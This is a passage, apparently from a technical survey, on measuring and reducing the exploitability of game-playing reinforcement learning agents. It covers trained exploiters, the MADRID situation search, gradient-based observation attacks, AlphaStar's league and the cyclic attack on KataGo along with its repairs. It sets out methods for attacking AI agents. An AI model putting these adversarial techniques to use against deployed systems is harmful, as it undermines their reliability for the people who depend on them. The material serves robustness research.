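No mix of these moves can do better than the best single move, so the opponent's best response is to play paper every time. The player's exploitability is 0.25, which means that the opponent averages one more win than loss every four games. The same calculation gives 0.1 for the earlier player who chose rock 40% of the time, and 1 for a player who always chooses rock.

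A best response to one opponent can do very badly against others. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper is the best response to an opponent who always plays rock, but it has an exploitability of 1 because scissors beats it every time. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues note in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) that adversaries trained against a leading Go program won over 97% of their games against it, although amateurs could easily beat these adversaries.

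Choosing between several agents at random makes them harder to exploit. A player who always plays rock, always paper or always scissors has an exploitability of 1, but a team that secretly picks one of these three players at random has an exploitability of 0. A random choice between agents is never more exploitable than its members are on average, because the opponent has to find one policy that works against all of them. MaNa faced this difficulty against the five AlphaStar agents of December 2018. An opponent who can recognise the agent within the first minute regains much of the advantage.

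### Why a full game allows only a lower bound

In rock-paper-scissors, it is enough to check three moves. StarCraft II allows far too many possible opponents for anyone to check them all. Researchers instead train a single opponent $\hat o$, called an exploiter, and measure how well it does. Since the best response does at least as well,

$$u(\hat o,\pi) - v \;\le\; e(\pi).$$

Suppose an exploiter wins 70% of its games and loses 30% in a game where $v = 0$. Its average result is 0.4, so the target's exploitability is at least 0.4, apart from sampling error. If the exploiter instead wins 30% and loses 70%, the bound is −0.4, which is uninformative because exploitability is never negative.

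The value $v$ is also a problem when the players have different races, because nobody knows how often Terran should beat Zerg under perfect play. A 60% win rate might therefore come from the races rather than from a flaw in the agent. If the two players swap races after every game, the match as a whole is symmetric and $v$ is 0.

An exploiter may lose because the target has no serious weakness, or because the exploiter did not train for long enough, started from bad weights or received an unhelpful reward. If a trick needs ten correct choices in a row, and an untrained exploiter makes each of them 10% of the time, it will carry out the trick by accident once in ten billion games on average. An exploiter rewarded only for winning will therefore almost never learn the trick.

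In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) show that how exploitable an agent appears depends on how the exploiter is trained. In one test, two simulated humanoids try to push each other out of a ring. An exploiter that learned only from wins and losses succeeded 37% of the time. The researchers then had GPT-4o, a large language model, write more detailed rewards, such as for staying upright and unbalancing the opponent. In each round, the model proposed four rewards, the researchers briefly trained an exploiter with each, and the model picked the most promising reward to improve on. After four rounds and 32 calls to the model, the resulting exploiter succeeded 60% of the time. Someone who had tested only the first exploiter could easily have concluded that the target was hard to beat.

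These exploiters could see the target's observations as well as their own, an advantage that an opponent in StarCraft II would not have. In a game with fog of war, this would reveal which of the exploiter's units the target had spotted.

An exploiter's win is stronger evidence than a loss, but the exploiter may simply be the better player. Researchers can check this by having it play other agents. If it beats the target 90% of the time but loses to agents that the target usually beats, the target is playing far below its general strength when it faces the exploiter.

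### How to train an exploiter

The procedure has five steps.

1. Freeze the target's weights and fix the match conditions, including the maps, the races and the limits on what the exploiter can see and how fast it can act. The target should keep drawing its actions at random as it normally does.
2. Train a new agent against the target. The exploiter has to play against the target but does not need to see its weights.
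3. Stop when the exploiter's win rate has levelled off. When comparing several targets, use the same learning algorithm and settings for each.
4. Freeze the exploiter too, and measure its win rate in fresh games with new random seeds.
5. Watch the replays to find out what triggers the target's mistakes, then have a person or a simple script try the same thing.

Freezing the target makes training much easier. Because the target no longer learns, the exploiter can treat it as part of the game, like the terrain, and any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm will work. But the exploiter may need a memory. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis that includes the FightLadder work, explains that an agent can act optimally on the current state alone if what happens next depends only on that state and the agent's action, under fixed rules. An exploiter cannot see the memory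 of an agent like AlphaStar, so it may have to remember how many raids it has already made to predict how the target will respond to the next one.

Fresh games are necessary because training produces many versions of the exploiter and researchers keep the best. If 20 versions each have a true win rate of 50% and play 100 games, the luckiest will appear to win about 59%, which is enough to suggest an exploit that doesn't exist.

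The win rate also doesn't show how the exploiter wins, and its policy is hard to interpret because it is another large neural network. The exploiter may have found a bug in the game or may rely on reactions that no human has. If a short script can reproduce the trick, other people can test it on other maps and against other versions of the agent. DeepMind used exploiters differently when training AlphaStar, to expose flaws that the main agents could then learn to correct.

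### Exploiters in Street Fighter

Li and colleagues trained exploiters against agents that play Street Fighter, with both sides playing Ryu. Street Fighter is a fighting game with no economy to run and no fog of war, but FightLadder simulates it at about 1,900 frames a second, 13 times as fast as SMACv2. That speed makes it practical to repeat a whole experiment several times.

They first trained a policy against the hardest built-in opponent with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Starting from this policy, they trained more agents with five methods that pit learners against each other. They then froze the starting policy and the highest-rated agents from each method, and trained a PPO exploiter against each one until the exploiter stopped improving. The table gives separate results for agents that play on the left and right of the screen. The exploiters' win rates are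 averages over three random seeds, shown with the spread.

| How the target trained | Best Elo rating (left / right) | Exploiter's win rate (left / right) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO against the built-in opponent only | Not rated | 0.99 ± 0.02 / 0.99 ± 0.01 |
| Independent learning, against the other side's latest version | 1082 / 1164 | 0.96 ± 0.03 / 0.91 ± 0.03 |
| Two-timescale learning, the same but with one side learning more slowly | 1080 / 919 | 0.96 ± 0.02 / 0.90 ± 0.05 |
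| Fictitious self-play, against all earlier versions equally often | 1079 / 1150 | 1.00 ± 0.00 / 0.95 ± 0.01 |
| Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), against a calculated mix of earlier versions | 1262 / 1517 | 0.97 ± 0.02 / 0.88 ± 0.05 |
| League training, as for AlphaStar | 1682 / 1503 | 0.94 ± 0.05 / 0.94 ± 0.00 |

The exploiter won far more than half its games against every target. Li and colleagues report its win rate as the exploitability, so a perfect policy scores 0.5 rather than 0, ignoring draws. A win rate $w$ converts to $2w - 1$ on the scale used for rock-paper-scissors, so 0.94 becomes 0.88.

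A high rating gave surprisingly little protection against exploiters. The best left-hand league agent was rated 600 points above the best left-hand agent from independent learning, which implies an expected score of about 97% against it. Exploiters beat the league agent 94% of the time and the independently trained one 96% of the time, a difference smaller than the spread between runs.

Li and colleagues conclude that league training and PSRO make policies more robust than training against the built-in opponent. The results give this some support, because an agent that loses 94% of its games instead of 99% wins six times as often, a difference of about 320 rating points. But the size of the improvement is uncertain, because there were three runs and the left-hand league agent's results had a spread of five percentage points. Fictitious self-play gave no improvement on the left.

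The targets were also fairly weak players. Among players on the same side of the screen, the built-in opponent was rated above every target except the left-hand league agent. An agent as strong as AlphaStar would probably be harder to exploit, so the 94% should not be assumed to apply to StarCraft II. The experiment does show that AlphaStar's training method is not enough to make an agent hard to exploit.

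People also found that they could beat the trained agents fairly consistently by staying in a defensive posture and kicking low at the right moment. Li and colleagues give no win rate for this trick, but the description is more useful than the 94% figure alone to someone who wants to repair the agents, because it shows what they cannot handle.

### Neutral units in StarCraft II battles

Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a variant of the exploiter procedure in the small StarCraft II battles of the SMAC benchmark. They froze agents that had learned to beat the built-in enemy, then trained neutral units that took no part in the fight. The neutral units' reward depended on damage to the frozen agents and delay to their task, which a second network estimated from what the neutral units could see.

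| Battle | Win rate normally | Win rate with trained neutral units |
|---|---|---|
| One marine against one marine | 100% | 4% |
| One colossus against 30 zerglings | 100% | 10% |
| Eight marines against eight marines | 95% | 8% |
| Ten mixed Terran units on each side | 96% | 0% |

The agents had presumably never met neutral units in training, so any extra units might have confused them. In the eight-marine battle, the win rate fell by about 80 percentage points when Peng and colleagues trained the neutral units with their own reward, but by about 20 with a reward from earlier research, so the mere presence of extra units cannot explain most of the drop. In a harder battle, six hydralisks against eight zealots, both rewards cut the win rate by about 90 points, so the presence of the units may have mattered more there. Neutral units that move at random would make a cleaner comparison.

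The attack does not require control over the game or the frozen agents, but it assumes that the attacker can add third-party units at will. A two-player StarCraft II match has no third party. The assumption fits road traffic better, where anyone can drive near another car. Peng and colleagues also tested the method in two driving simulations, where the success rate fell from 100% to 12% on a highway and from 72% to 28% at an intersection.

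For StarCraft II, the result is best read as evidence about SMAC agents, which can lose nearly every battle when conditions differ modestly from those in training.

### Searching over situations

An exploiter has to find a weakness and learn to steer the game towards it. A situation search needs no steering because it starts the game in the situation to be tested.

Samvelyan and colleagues developed such a search, called MADRID, and used it on TiZero. TiZero plays simulated eleven-a-side football, with a separate learned agent for each player except the goalkeeper. It had trained for 45 days and was the strongest agent available for the game.

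A situation in MADRID consists of the positions of the ball and the 20 outfield players. To judge whether TiZero plays a situation badly, the method has another policy, called a reference, take over one of the two teams. If $V(A,B)$ is the average result of $A$ against $B$ from that position, with 1 for scoring, −1 for conceding and 0 for no goal, the estimated regret is

$$V(\text{reference}, \text{TiZero}) - V(\text{TiZero}, \text{TiZero}).$$

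Suppose that in four tries from the same position, the reference scores three times and never concedes, while TiZero concedes once and never scores. The regret is $0.75 - (-0.25) = 1$. The subtraction keeps the search from filling up with hopeless positions, because the reference concedes in those too and the regret is zero.

The search sorts situations into 160 areas of the pitch by the ball's position. For each area and each of 51 references, it keeps the situation with the highest regret found so far. The references are 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training and three built-in bots. At each step, the program picks a stored situation, shifts the players and the ball slightly at random, and measures the regret over four repetitions. The new situation replaces the one stored for its area if its regret is higher. Each try lasts at most 128 time steps, compared with 3,000 in a full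 match.

TiZero did slightly better than the references in random situations. After the search, a nominally weaker reference did better than TiZero in about 90% of the stored situations, and references scored against TiZero in about 70%. A version of the search that generated every situation from scratch, instead of modifying earlier finds, fell behind as the search went on.

The method is prone to picking lucky results, just as researchers are when they choose the best version of an exploiter. If TiZero and a reference are equally good in some situation and each scores half the time, the regret measured over four repetitions will still vary by chance, and the highest of 20 such measurements will average more than 0.6. New repetitions of the stored situations would remove this bias. The bias probably does not explain most of the results, however, since the replays show recognisable mistakes.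 TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside, shot into its own goal without pressure, took shots from narrow angles and failed to pass to teammates in better positions.

TiZero also had trouble with opponents who moved slowly with the ball. Its players always sprinted, and they tried to block opponents rather than tackle them. In one example, an opponent walked past three defenders and scored.

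Some of these findings would be more useful to an opponent than others. No team can arrange all 20 players on the pitch as it likes, so a blunder that occurs only in one odd arrangement may never come up in a match. But any opponent can run slowly whenever it has the ball. Playing full matches with and without slow running would show whether it is an exploit.

MADRID finds only weaknesses that at least one reference can reveal. If TiZero and all 51 references make the same mistake, the regret is zero. Like an exploiter's win rate, the regret is therefore a lower bound. Stronger references, saved later in TiZero's training, revealed more severe weaknesses. Outsiders normally don't have these saved versions, but they could use the built-in bots, which did about as well as versions from the middle of training.

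A similar search could have tested AlphaStar's response to MaNa's raids. DeepMind could have started games with the army at various distances from home and various numbers of raiders in the base. Comparing the agent's results in each case with those of a reference policy that ignored the raid or left a few defenders behind would have shown whether the agent was wrong to bring the whole army back. DeepMind would have needed to set both the starting position and the agent's memory, which would have had to contain a plausible history of the game.

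### Disturbing observations and actions

In a disturbance test, the game proceeds normally but the researchers alter what the agent sees or does. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues, 2023) tests agents that command simulated military forces on two custom StarCraft II maps. On one map, the agent's side attacks across a dry riverbed, and on the other it defends a base. The agent commands five groups, such as tanks and aircraft. Each order either sends a group to attack one of nine areas of the map or does nothing.

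The agent sees an image of the map, 256 by 256 pixels, and a list of 287 numbers. Before each decision, the attack changes these inputs slightly. If $x$ is the original input, the altered one is

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sgn}\!\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big),$$

where $f$ is the agent's network, $y$ is the choice it would otherwise consider best, and $L$ measures how far its output is from that choice. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether raising or lowering each input value would move the agent away from its preferred choice. The attack then shifts every value by the same small amount, $\varepsilon$, in the harmful direction.

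Dabholkar and colleagues ran 100 games at each strength of attack. In most cases, the median reward fell steeply even at an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 or 0.08, and they judged 0.1 the best compromise between doing damage and staying hard to see. At that strength, the attacking side's aircraft, which were essential to winning, finished with 2% of their health on average. The image mattered much more than the list of numbers, as small changes to the image alone did nearly as much harm as changes to both.

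Some of the disturbed behaviour resembled AlphaStar's play against MaNa. The troops often moved back and forth around a single position, and in the defensive scenario they retreated from an enemy that they would normally have pursued. An army that wavers can therefore be reacting to false information, although AlphaStar was not, since the raiders really were in its base.

One agent, trained on the riverbed scenario with a different algorithm, A3C, seemed to resist the attack, but it earned much less reward than the PPO agent even without interference. Dabholkar and colleagues then stopped training a PPO agent after 1 million steps instead of about 40 million, and it resisted the attack in a similar way. Both weak agents tended to choose the same actions whatever small changes the attack made to their inputs. An agent that always gives the same order cannot be misled, but it plays poorly.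 Results from disturbance tests should therefore always appear next to the agent's normal performance.

The test makes strong assumptions about the attacker, who must intercept the agent's observations and know its network in full. Dabholkar and colleagues imagine an enemy who hacks into battlefield sensors. An opponent in an ordinary StarCraft II match can't intercept observations or inspect the network, and can influence what the agent sees only through legal play, such as moving units in and out of the fog. The experiment is also weak evidence about accidental noise, because the attack uses the most harmful change it can compute, and random errors of the same size would probably do less damage.

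Researchers can disturb actions instead. Jiang and colleagues also trained a program to find critical states, the moments when a bad action harms the target most. This method doesn't use the language model. The program learns when to replace the target's action with a random one to lower the target's reward as much as possible with a limited number of replacements.

In the sumo game, the target failed 65% of the time without interference, 68% when random actions replaced its own at randomly chosen moments, and 88% when the same number of replacements came at critical states. In a simulation of cars merging onto a highway, the figures were 43%, 47% and 72%. The program evidently finds moments when a mistake is especially harmful, but because it forces the mistakes, it doesn't show when the agent would make them on its own. Jiang and colleagues used the critical states to guide an exploiter,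 which had to cause mistakes through its own play. This raised the exploiter's success rate in the sumo game from 60% to 65%.

### Comparing the methods

Human testers, including members of the public who played OpenAI's bots, remain the most realistic test, but each can play only a limited number of games. The automatic methods can run far more games, but they rely on assumptions that a real match may not satisfy.

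| Method | Cost | Realism | What it means to find nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers | Little computing, but a lot of skilled players' time | High, since they play whole games under the normal rules | These players found no trick in the time they had |
| Trained exploiter | High, because a new agent has to learn the game or at least a way to win it | High if the exploiter has the same view and speed limits as a real opponent | Very little, unless the same procedure has found weaknesses in comparable agents |
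| Situation search | Moderate, with many short games but no new network to train | Mixed, since some positions may never arise in a match | No reference did better in the situations tried |
| Disturbance test | Low once the agent is trained | Low for an ordinary match, higher where an attacker could tamper with sensors | This attack failed, perhaps because the agent pays little attention to its inputs |

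Researchers can make a negative result more informative by measuring how often their method finds weaknesses that they already know about. Suppose there is an even chance that an agent has a serious weakness. If the method detects such weaknesses 90% of the time, a search that finds nothing lowers the chance to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5} \approx 9\%.$$

If the method detects weaknesses only 20% of the time, a search that finds none lowers the chance that one exists from 50% to 44%. OpenAI's 2017 Dota 2 bot would have been a good test because it had a known weakness to creep pulling. An exploiter that failed to discover this trick, or anything as effective, would have been a poor guide to whether the next bot was safe. Even a high detection rate on old weaknesses may overstate how well the method finds new ones, since people probably find the easiest weaknesses first.

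The methods also work well in sequence. A situation search can find positions that the agent plays badly. An exploiter can then train from a point close to one of these positions, and later from earlier and earlier points in the game. If it learns to reach the position from a normal start, an opponent can bring the weakness about. Human players can then try the same approach to see whether the exploit depends on abilities that only a machine has.

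## Whether further training removes exploits

Once developers know how opponents beat an agent, they can train it further against that exploit. If the exploit is a policy $o_1$, successful training lowers $u(o_1,\pi)$, its average result against the agent. But exploitability depends on the best possible opponent, so it falls only if no other exploit works as well as the old one did. Developers therefore need to check both that the old exploit has stopped working and that a new exploiter, trained against the repaired agent, fails to find another.

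### Patching a single exploit

On the Monday of The International in August 2017, Pajkatt beat OpenAI's bot with an early magic wand. OpenAI responded with the simplest kind of repair, adding his items to the approved list for training. The bots then faced early wands in self-play and could learn which fights to avoid against an opponent who had one.

The patch probably worked, but the evidence is indirect. Later versions of the bot beat stronger players that week, and Sumail called the version he lost to "unbeatable". But OpenAI reports no rematch in which anyone tried the early wand again, and the bot also improved in other ways between Monday and Thursday.

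Visitors to the tournament found three tricks that OpenAI wrote it could fix in much the same way. This is plausible for the two items that gave players extra speed, since OpenAI could add them to the approved list too. Creep pulling is harder to patch because it is a way of playing, not an item. OpenAI would have had to make some training opponents lead creeps around the map, and keep them doing it after the bot had learned to counter it.

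Further training against an exploit can also make the agent worse at ordinary play. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) describes an earlier experiment with simulated humanoids in which researchers trained an agent further against the adversary that had beaten it. The agent learned to resist that adversary, but it lost to a new one trained in the same way and did worse against its normal opponent.

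### Randomising the training games

Randomisation during training is meant to prepare an agent for situations that nobody has listed, whereas a patch requires someone to find the exploit first. OpenAI's first Dota agent, in March 2017, beat scripted bots but "got confused against humans". OpenAI then randomly varied the units' health, speed, starting level and other properties during training, and the agent began to beat people. Later, when a tester was consistently beating the one-against-one bot, OpenAI increased the variation and the tester started to lose.

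In a standard game, two copies of the same agent tend to stay evenly matched and meet in the same few places. If one of them is randomly given extra health or speed, it can attack when it would normally retreat, and the other has to respond. Such random changes raise $d(s)$, the frequency of situation $s$ in training, for many situations that ordinary self-play would rarely reach.

The tester's results are encouraging, but OpenAI does not give the number of games or compare the bot with one trained for the same extra time without the added variation. That comparison matters because more self-play alone can remove some flaws. For example, the 2017 bot learned to counter its own baiting tactic through self-play because copies of the bot were using it against each other.

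Randomisation also covers only the properties that designers vary, and only within the range they choose. OpenAI had varied speed in training, yet visitors in August could still beat the bot by buying items that made them faster. OpenAI may have reduced the variation by then, or the bot may have faced fast opponents but none that used their speed to hunt it from the first minute, since varying units' properties doesn't ensure that opponents use them cleverly.

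OpenAI kept these randomisations when training OpenAI Five and added one for strategy. At the start of each training game, it assigned every hero to some of the map's three lanes, the main paths between the bases, and penalised the hero for leaving them until a randomly chosen time. This forced the team to play from arrangements it would not otherwise have used.

### AlphaStar's league

The league that trained the later AlphaStar had twelve learning agents of three kinds. Vinyals and colleagues regularly added frozen copies of these agents to the league, and by the end it contained almost 900 distinct players.

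| Kind of agent | Number | Opponents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3, one per race | Past players from the whole league, and current main agents | To become the final AlphaStar |
| Main exploiter | 3, one per race | Current main agents only | To find flaws in the main agents |
| League exploiter | 6, two per race | Past players from the whole league | To find flaws that the whole league shares |

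The exploiters didn't need to play well in general. DeepMind periodically reset them to the agent trained only by imitation, so that they would find new weaknesses instead of refining an old exploit. Frozen copies of the exploiters stayed in the league, where the main agents had to keep playing against them.

With hundreds of past players available, most practice games would be wasted on opponents that the agent already beats. Main agents and league exploiters therefore used *prioritised fictitious self-play*, which picks each past player in proportion to how often it beats the learner. If $w_i$ is the learner's win rate against player $i$, and there are no draws, the chance of meeting that player next is

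$$p_i = \frac{1-w_i}{\sum_j (1-w_j)}.$$

In an example with three opponents, the agent starts with one bad match-up and then improves it from 30% to 80%.

| Opponent | Win rate at first | Share of games | Win rate later | Share of games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 8% | 90% | 14% |
| B | 60% | 33% | 60% | 57% |
| C | 30% | 58% | 80% | 29% |

The agent first plays mostly against C. Once it can handle C, it plays B most often. In a league of 900 past players, if the agent beats one of them 30% of the time and each of the others 95% of the time, the rule picks the difficult player about 14 times as often as a uniform choice would.

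In DeepMind's one-map experiments, this rule produced agents rated 1,273 Elo, against 1,143 for a uniform choice among past players. The rule seems to have helped the agents learn faster, but it hardly changed how much they forgot. Their worst win rate against any past version averaged 70% with the rule and 69% without it. The rule also has no effect on tricks that no player in the league uses, which is why the league needs exploiters.

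Vinyals and colleagues tested the exploiters' contribution by building the league up one kind of agent at a time.

| League | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

The last column is the paper's measure of exploitability, where higher is better. Roughly, it measures how well the best mixture of agents from one league does against the best mixture from another. The full league's main agents were 284 points above those that trained without exploiters, which implies an expected score of about 84% against them. So the exploiters made the main agents stronger and the league harder to exploit.

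Both columns measure performance against other agents from DeepMind's experiments. They don't show how the main agents would do against a new exploiter trained against them for weeks. Adding exploiters may also have increased the total amount of training, so some of the gain could come from the extra computation.

Few other groups could check these results at full scale. Each of the twelve agents trained on 32 of Google's specialised processors for 44 days. The total was about 17,000 processor-days, three quarters of which went to exploiters. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a study of league training for StarCraft II with less computing power, started from AlphaStar's design but could generate games at only 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and learn from them at 1/30.

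### How reliable did the league make AlphaStar?

In January 2019, DeepMind wrote that its league finds the approaches that are "most reliable and least likely to go wrong", and suggested that similar training could help make AI safer in fields such as energy. The claim concerned the earlier league, and the same post reported that MaNa beat an agent trained against that league.

The best evidence that further training removes exploits comes from the later league. Vinyals and colleagues trained a separate set of validation agents to follow particular human strategies and kept them out of the league. The main agents did better against these validation agents as training went on, so their improvement carried over to opponents they had never practised against. (According to a figure caption in the same paper, the proportion of validation agents that beat the main agents rose over time. That would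 mean the opposite, but the caption also calls this a sign of robustness, so the wording is probably a mistake.) However, the validation agents followed known strategies and were not trained to find flaws.

Vinyals and colleagues also took the decline in the main exploiters' performance over time as a sign of robustness. This decline is harder to interpret because they rated every player against the entire league. An exploiter that became more specialised could lose rating while beating its target as often as before. The exploiters also restarted from the imitation-only agent after each reset, so they had to improve more to catch up as the main agents got stronger.

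The third piece of evidence is that the least exploitable mixture of players in the league gave little weight to old versions. This is good evidence that the newest agents had not become vulnerable to earlier opponents while learning to beat recent ones. Such forgetting was one of the main problems with plain self-play.

Two cases count against treating "least likely to go wrong" as a general property of league training, though neither settles the matter, for the reasons already given. Exploiters in Street Fighter beat league-trained agents in 94% of games, and the midpoint version of AlphaStar walled in its own units after 27 days in the league. There is good support for the narrower claim that the league protected AlphaStar against the kinds of strategy the league contained and some similar ones.

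### What a larger population buys

Czempin and Gleave tested population training in games small enough to allow repeated attacks. They trained one agent, the protagonist, against $n$ opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. Then they froze the protagonist and trained new adversaries against it, as the second test of a repair requires. Each opponent trained for as long as the protagonist, so the procedure required $n+1$ times as much training as ordinary self-play.

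In Laser Tag, two agents on a grid score points by hitting each other with a beam of light. Self-play agents trained for 25 million steps, and new adversaries needed fewer than 15 million on average to start beating them. Against a protagonist that had trained with 80 opponents, using 81 times as much computation, the adversaries needed almost twice as long.

Population training gave only temporary protection, since adversaries that kept training eventually beat the population-trained agents on average. The adversaries' average results against self-play agents got worse after about 20 million steps, so self-play looked like the better defence by the end of the experiment. Czempin and Gleave suggest that training against self-play agents is less stable. Some self-play agents were hard to attack and others easy, while the population-trained agents varied less.

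The agent was easier to defend in the second game, Simple Push. One player knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and the other has to work it out by watching. The attack succeeded only after the researchers let the players send each other meaningless messages, which a perfect player would ignore. Training against two opponents made the agent much more robust, and adding more opponents brought no clear benefit. New adversaries then needed at least as much training as the agent to outperform it, and even with twice as much, their advantage was small.

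Czempin and Gleave think the number of opponents needed may depend on how many broad strategies a game allows, rather than on how many positions it has. StarCraft II allows far more strategies than Simple Push, which has only a handful. If Czempin and Gleave are right, an effective population for StarCraft II would have to be large and varied, and training each member takes a lot of compute.

One practical argument is that doubling the resources needed for an attack might be enough to prevent it, because a developer can limit how many games outsiders play against an agent and many attackers have little computing power. This argument suits an agent behind a company's server better than one that anyone can download and run.

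### Adversaries that have to play sensibly

Training against adversaries can also fail when the agents are on the same team, because an adversary rewarded only for lowering its teammate's score can avoid cooperating. No improvement by the teammate will then help. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one of the adversary's actions earns both players −1 whatever the teammate does. The adversary always chooses that action, so its teammate learns nothing.

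Their solution is to require the adversary's policy to be a best response to at least one policy that a partner might use. In symbols, the adversary's policy $\pi_a$ must satisfy

$$\pi_a \in \mathrm{BR}(\pi') \quad \text{for some possible partner } \pi'.$$

The adversary can then be difficult to work with, but it cannot sabotage its teammate. In the example, the teammate learns to choose between two actions with equal probability and earns at least 0.5 on average with any partner who satisfies the rule. To enforce the rule during training, Lauffer and colleagues add a second agent, the manipulator. The adversary learns only to play well with the manipulator, which plays in ways that make the adversary difficult for others to work with.

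The method exposed a weakness in agents trained to play Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A self-play agent that scored 240 with a copy of itself scored 4.6 with the adversary. It had learned to expect its partner to move clockwise round the kitchen, and the adversary moved counterclockwise.

Lauffer and colleagues also tested repaired agents against new attacks. In a game where two players earn rewards for collecting coins of the same colour without seeing where the other is, a self-play agent scored 0.98 in training but 0.16 under the most damaging new attack. An agent trained with one version of their method scored 0.93 in training and at least 0.84 under the same set of attacks. The repair held up against newly trained adversaries, but the game is tiny and the attackers were restricted to rational play.

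The result has limited relevance to a match between two StarCraft II players. In a zero-sum game, it already makes sense to hurt the opponent, so the method becomes ordinary adversarial training. The result is more relevant to teams, such as the units in SMAC or the five heroes of a Dota 2 side, when an agent has to play with unfamiliar partners. Lauffer and colleagues did not test the method on a real-time strategy game.

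### The attack on KataGo

Researchers have tested whether further training removes exploits most thoroughly in Go, because they can run its strongest open-source program, KataGo, as often as they like. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the size of the search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move.

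In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries against frozen versions of KataGo. The first adversary caused KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. The researchers then added a fixed rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing was safe, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

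Researchers repeated the attack on the patched program and found a much more serious flaw. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounds and captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

This *cyclic attack* also worked without the rule about passing, and even a very large search did not stop it.

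| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 search visits per move. At 10 million visits, it takes more than an hour per move on good home hardware. Training the adversary took 14% as much computation as training KataGo, and the adversary still loses to amateurs, so it wins by exploiting a specific weakness rather than by playing good Go.

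Other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs would normally win none. People did far better because they could adapt the idea. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. Other players have since used the attack against several programs.

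### Three attempts at a repair

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network, even when that network used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, adding about 50% to its original training computation. Using a slightly different version of the same attack, it won 47% of 400 games against the new network playing with 4,096 visits.

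Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined this defence and two others. The KataGo networks they attacked had at least twice as much training on cyclic positions as the May 2023 network. The second defence, *iterated adversarial training*, alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary, compared with the few tenths of a percent that its developers devoted to special positions. The third defence was a new Go program trained with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods, which might have explained why it misjudged large rings.

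| Defence | Result against known attacks | Result against newly trained attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from chosen positions | Never lost to the original adversary | Lost 91% at 512 visits to one attack, and 56% at 65,536 visits to another |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Lost a low single-digit percentage | Lost 81% at 512 visits to one attack, and 42% at 65,536 visits to another |
| Vision transformer | Lost 2.5% at 512 visits to the original adversary, without having trained against it | Lost 78% at 65,536 visits |

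Training from chosen positions did not cover a new kind of exploit, which accounts for the 91%. In this *gift attack*, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network's input marks the forbidden moves. The attack becomes less effective as KataGo searches more, unlike the strongest cyclic attacks. In February 2024, the developers added positions from the gift attack and a recent cyclic attack to the training games. The network that lost 56% of its games to another cyclic attack dates from May 2024.

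In the iterated training, KataGo learned to beat each adversary and usually all the earlier ones. Yet all nine adversaries won by capturing a ring. They varied the ring's size, its position and the stones inside it, differences that barely matter to a human defender. KataGo seems to have learned to defend against particular rings rather than against ring captures in general.

If KataGo hypothetically had 1,000 exploitable variants and each round of training removed 1% of those remaining, about 914 would be left after nine rounds. If each round removed half, about two would be left. An attacker needs only one, so the number of rounds matters much less than how well the training in each round generalizes to other variants.

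The repairs did make attacks harder. One new adversary won 81% of its games against the nine-round KataGo at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and more training didn't help it. The original attack, by contrast, had quickly gone from working at low search budgets to working at high ones. Even so, the new adversary had used less than 5% of the computation spent on the defended program, and the more powerful one that won 42% at 65,536 visits had used 26%.

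Those percentages compare the computation used for the attack with all the computation used to train the defended program, including its original training. Within the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues see some reason for optimism in this, because defending against a known attack takes relatively little computation. A much faster way to find varied attacks might therefore let researchers defend against enough of the possible attacks. They also suggest population methods, and programs that keep learning while an opponent is trying to exploit them. Such programs would change during the attack, whereas every attack here relied on a frozen target.

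The transformer's failure rules out the convolutional network as the sole explanation. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely one, but they say a much deeper transformer, or another design, might do better.

### How far Go resembles StarCraft II and Dota 2

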